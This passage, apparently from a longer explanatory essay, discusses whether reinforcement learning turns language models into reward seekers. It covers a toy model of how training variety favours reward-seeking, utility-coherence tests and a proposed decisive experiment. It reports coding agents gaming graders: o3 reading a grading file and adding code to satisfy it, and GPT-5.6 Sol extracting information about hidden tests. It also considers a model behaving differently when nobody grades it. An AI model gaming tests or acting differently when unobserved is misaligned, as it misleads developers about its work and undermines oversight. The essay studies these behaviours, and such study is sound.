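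In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose makers had published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. This was one person's project for a training course and does not overturn the result for o3, but it counts against the idea that this kind of training always makes a model seek reward.

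### When training would favour reward-seeking

The number of kinds of task covered in training might explain why some models come to seek reward and others do not. Suppose a model can succeed at each kind of task either through a habit specific to it or by working out what the grader rewards. Suppose also that each habit starts out 1,000 times as strong as reward-seeking, and that every round of training makes whatever succeeded 10% stronger.

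After 100 rounds on a single kind of task, the habit and reward-seeking have grown by the same factor, so the habit is still 1,000 times as strong. If the same 100 rounds are split evenly among ten kinds of task, each habit grows in only ten rounds, by a total factor of 2.6. Reward-seeking grows in all 100 rounds, by a total factor of nearly 14,000, and ends up about five times as strong as each habit.

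*Physics of RL* works out a toy model of this kind, in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate, however improbable it is at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires the variety to rise by roughly the same factor. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports experiments testing it with different training pipelines and models.

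The framework concerns how common a trait becomes, so it does not by itself show whether a system maximises anything or has the goal its designers specified. But it makes much of the dispute with Turner a question of degree. Both sides can agree that training strengthens whatever succeeded and still disagree about how often reasoning about reward occurs and how much it helps. In the example with ten kinds of task, training could again favour habits if working out what the grader rewards succeeded less often than a good habit did.

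### Coding agents that work for the test

Coding tasks give a model many chances to score well without doing the work, because a program usually grades them. In one o3 transcript, the model found the grading file and added irrelevant text-handling code to its program because the file checked for it. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the early and late o3 checkpoints chose their final action to satisfy the grader in 39–42% of transcripts and reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32%.

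Released models do this too. The evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for a public model with that test setup.

Such cheating shows that a system does not reliably do what its designers wanted, but it does not show that the system is maximising reward. A model might have learned only a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, and use it without considering a grader. Højmark and colleagues looked for a broader responsiveness to graders in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in that of Kimi K2.5, another open model. Redwood had also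 judged that the Kimi model learned a weaker tendency to cheat. Learning to cheat can therefore make a model more responsive to its grader in general, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

Further training may not stop a model from pursuing the grader's approval instead of its developers' aims. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants gets the same reward as one that shares those aims, so training does not penalise the difference. For example, if developers penalise a model for breaking a promise, it may learn only that this grader checks whether promises are kept.

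### Do a model's choices fit a utility function?

A system could also maximise something other than reward. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, examines whether language models have coherent values of their own or merely repeat opinions from their training data. It tests whether one consistent utility function fits a model's choices across many scenarios, and reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences.

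A model can fail this kind of test, whereas Dewey's all-or-nothing utility function fits any behaviour. Suppose a model prefers saving a forest to saving a museum 75% of the time, and saving the museum to saving a bridge 75% of the time. Each preference has odds of three to one. If the model is noisily rational, these odds multiply, so it should prefer the forest to the bridge with odds of nine to one, or 90% of the time. A rate near 50% would count against the model having a single scale of value.

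Passing the test supports the claim that a model's stated preferences have the structure of a utility function. It does not show that the model acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. A reader could consistently rank the endings of a hundred novels without trying to make any of them happen. Passing also does not show that the model has the values its developers specified, and *Utility Engineering* treats the values it finds as having emerged by default.

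An AI system's stated preferences may differ widely from its actions. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues from his own use of recent models that the part that talks to people does not seem to control the part that writes code. He compares the talking part to an ambassador who sincerely wants peace while his government prepares for war. He did not run an experiment, but his informal observation gives researchers a reason to test choices that have consequences within a task, as the broken-promise test does.

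*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests describing models in terms of computations that influence a system's actions and that particular contexts can activate. A cleaning robot, for example, might have a pattern that makes it grab any rubbish in the middle of its view. A language model could have separate patterns for considering the grader, keeping promises and finishing tasks, and the situation would determine which has the most influence. This would fit the partial gaps in the experiments better than a single utility function does, but nobody can test a description this flexible until it yields predictions.

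### An experiment that could decide

The dispute with Turner is about what a model does when reward, old habits and the developers' wishes favour different actions. To test this, researchers could train several copies of one model with equal computing power but different numbers of task types, then change the copies' beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. They would have to confirm that each copy recalled its new beliefs during the tasks, since they could not otherwise tell whether it had forgotten those beliefs or ignored them.

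Suppose the developers want working programs, and passing tests earned reward throughout training. Three conditions would separate the possibilities:

| What the model now believes | If it seeks reward | If it follows old habits | If it has the developers' goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards a strange format that breaks the program | Uses the format | Tries to pass the tests | Writes a working program |
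| The tests are faulty, and neither the grader nor the developers want them passed | Ignores the tests | Tries to pass the tests | Ignores the tests |
| Nobody will grade the work | Has no reason to finish | Tries to pass the tests | Writes a working program |

The results would support those who expect reward-seeking if copies with more varied training increasingly behaved as in the second column, and Turner's side if even the most varied training mostly produced the behaviour in the third. A model that sought reward only to avoid modification would be harder to identify, because it might pursue some other aim when nobody was grading.

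To find out whether the model was maximising anything, researchers would also have to vary the number of points at stake. If a reward maximiser broke a program for 10 points but not for 5, its threshold should stay the same when a different kind of grader awarded the points. The threshold would probably vary between graders if the model were acting out of habit.

The last column matters most for Dewey's claim. If a model kept writing working programs in all three conditions, across many new kinds of task, that would be evidence that training had given it something close to the goal its designers chose.
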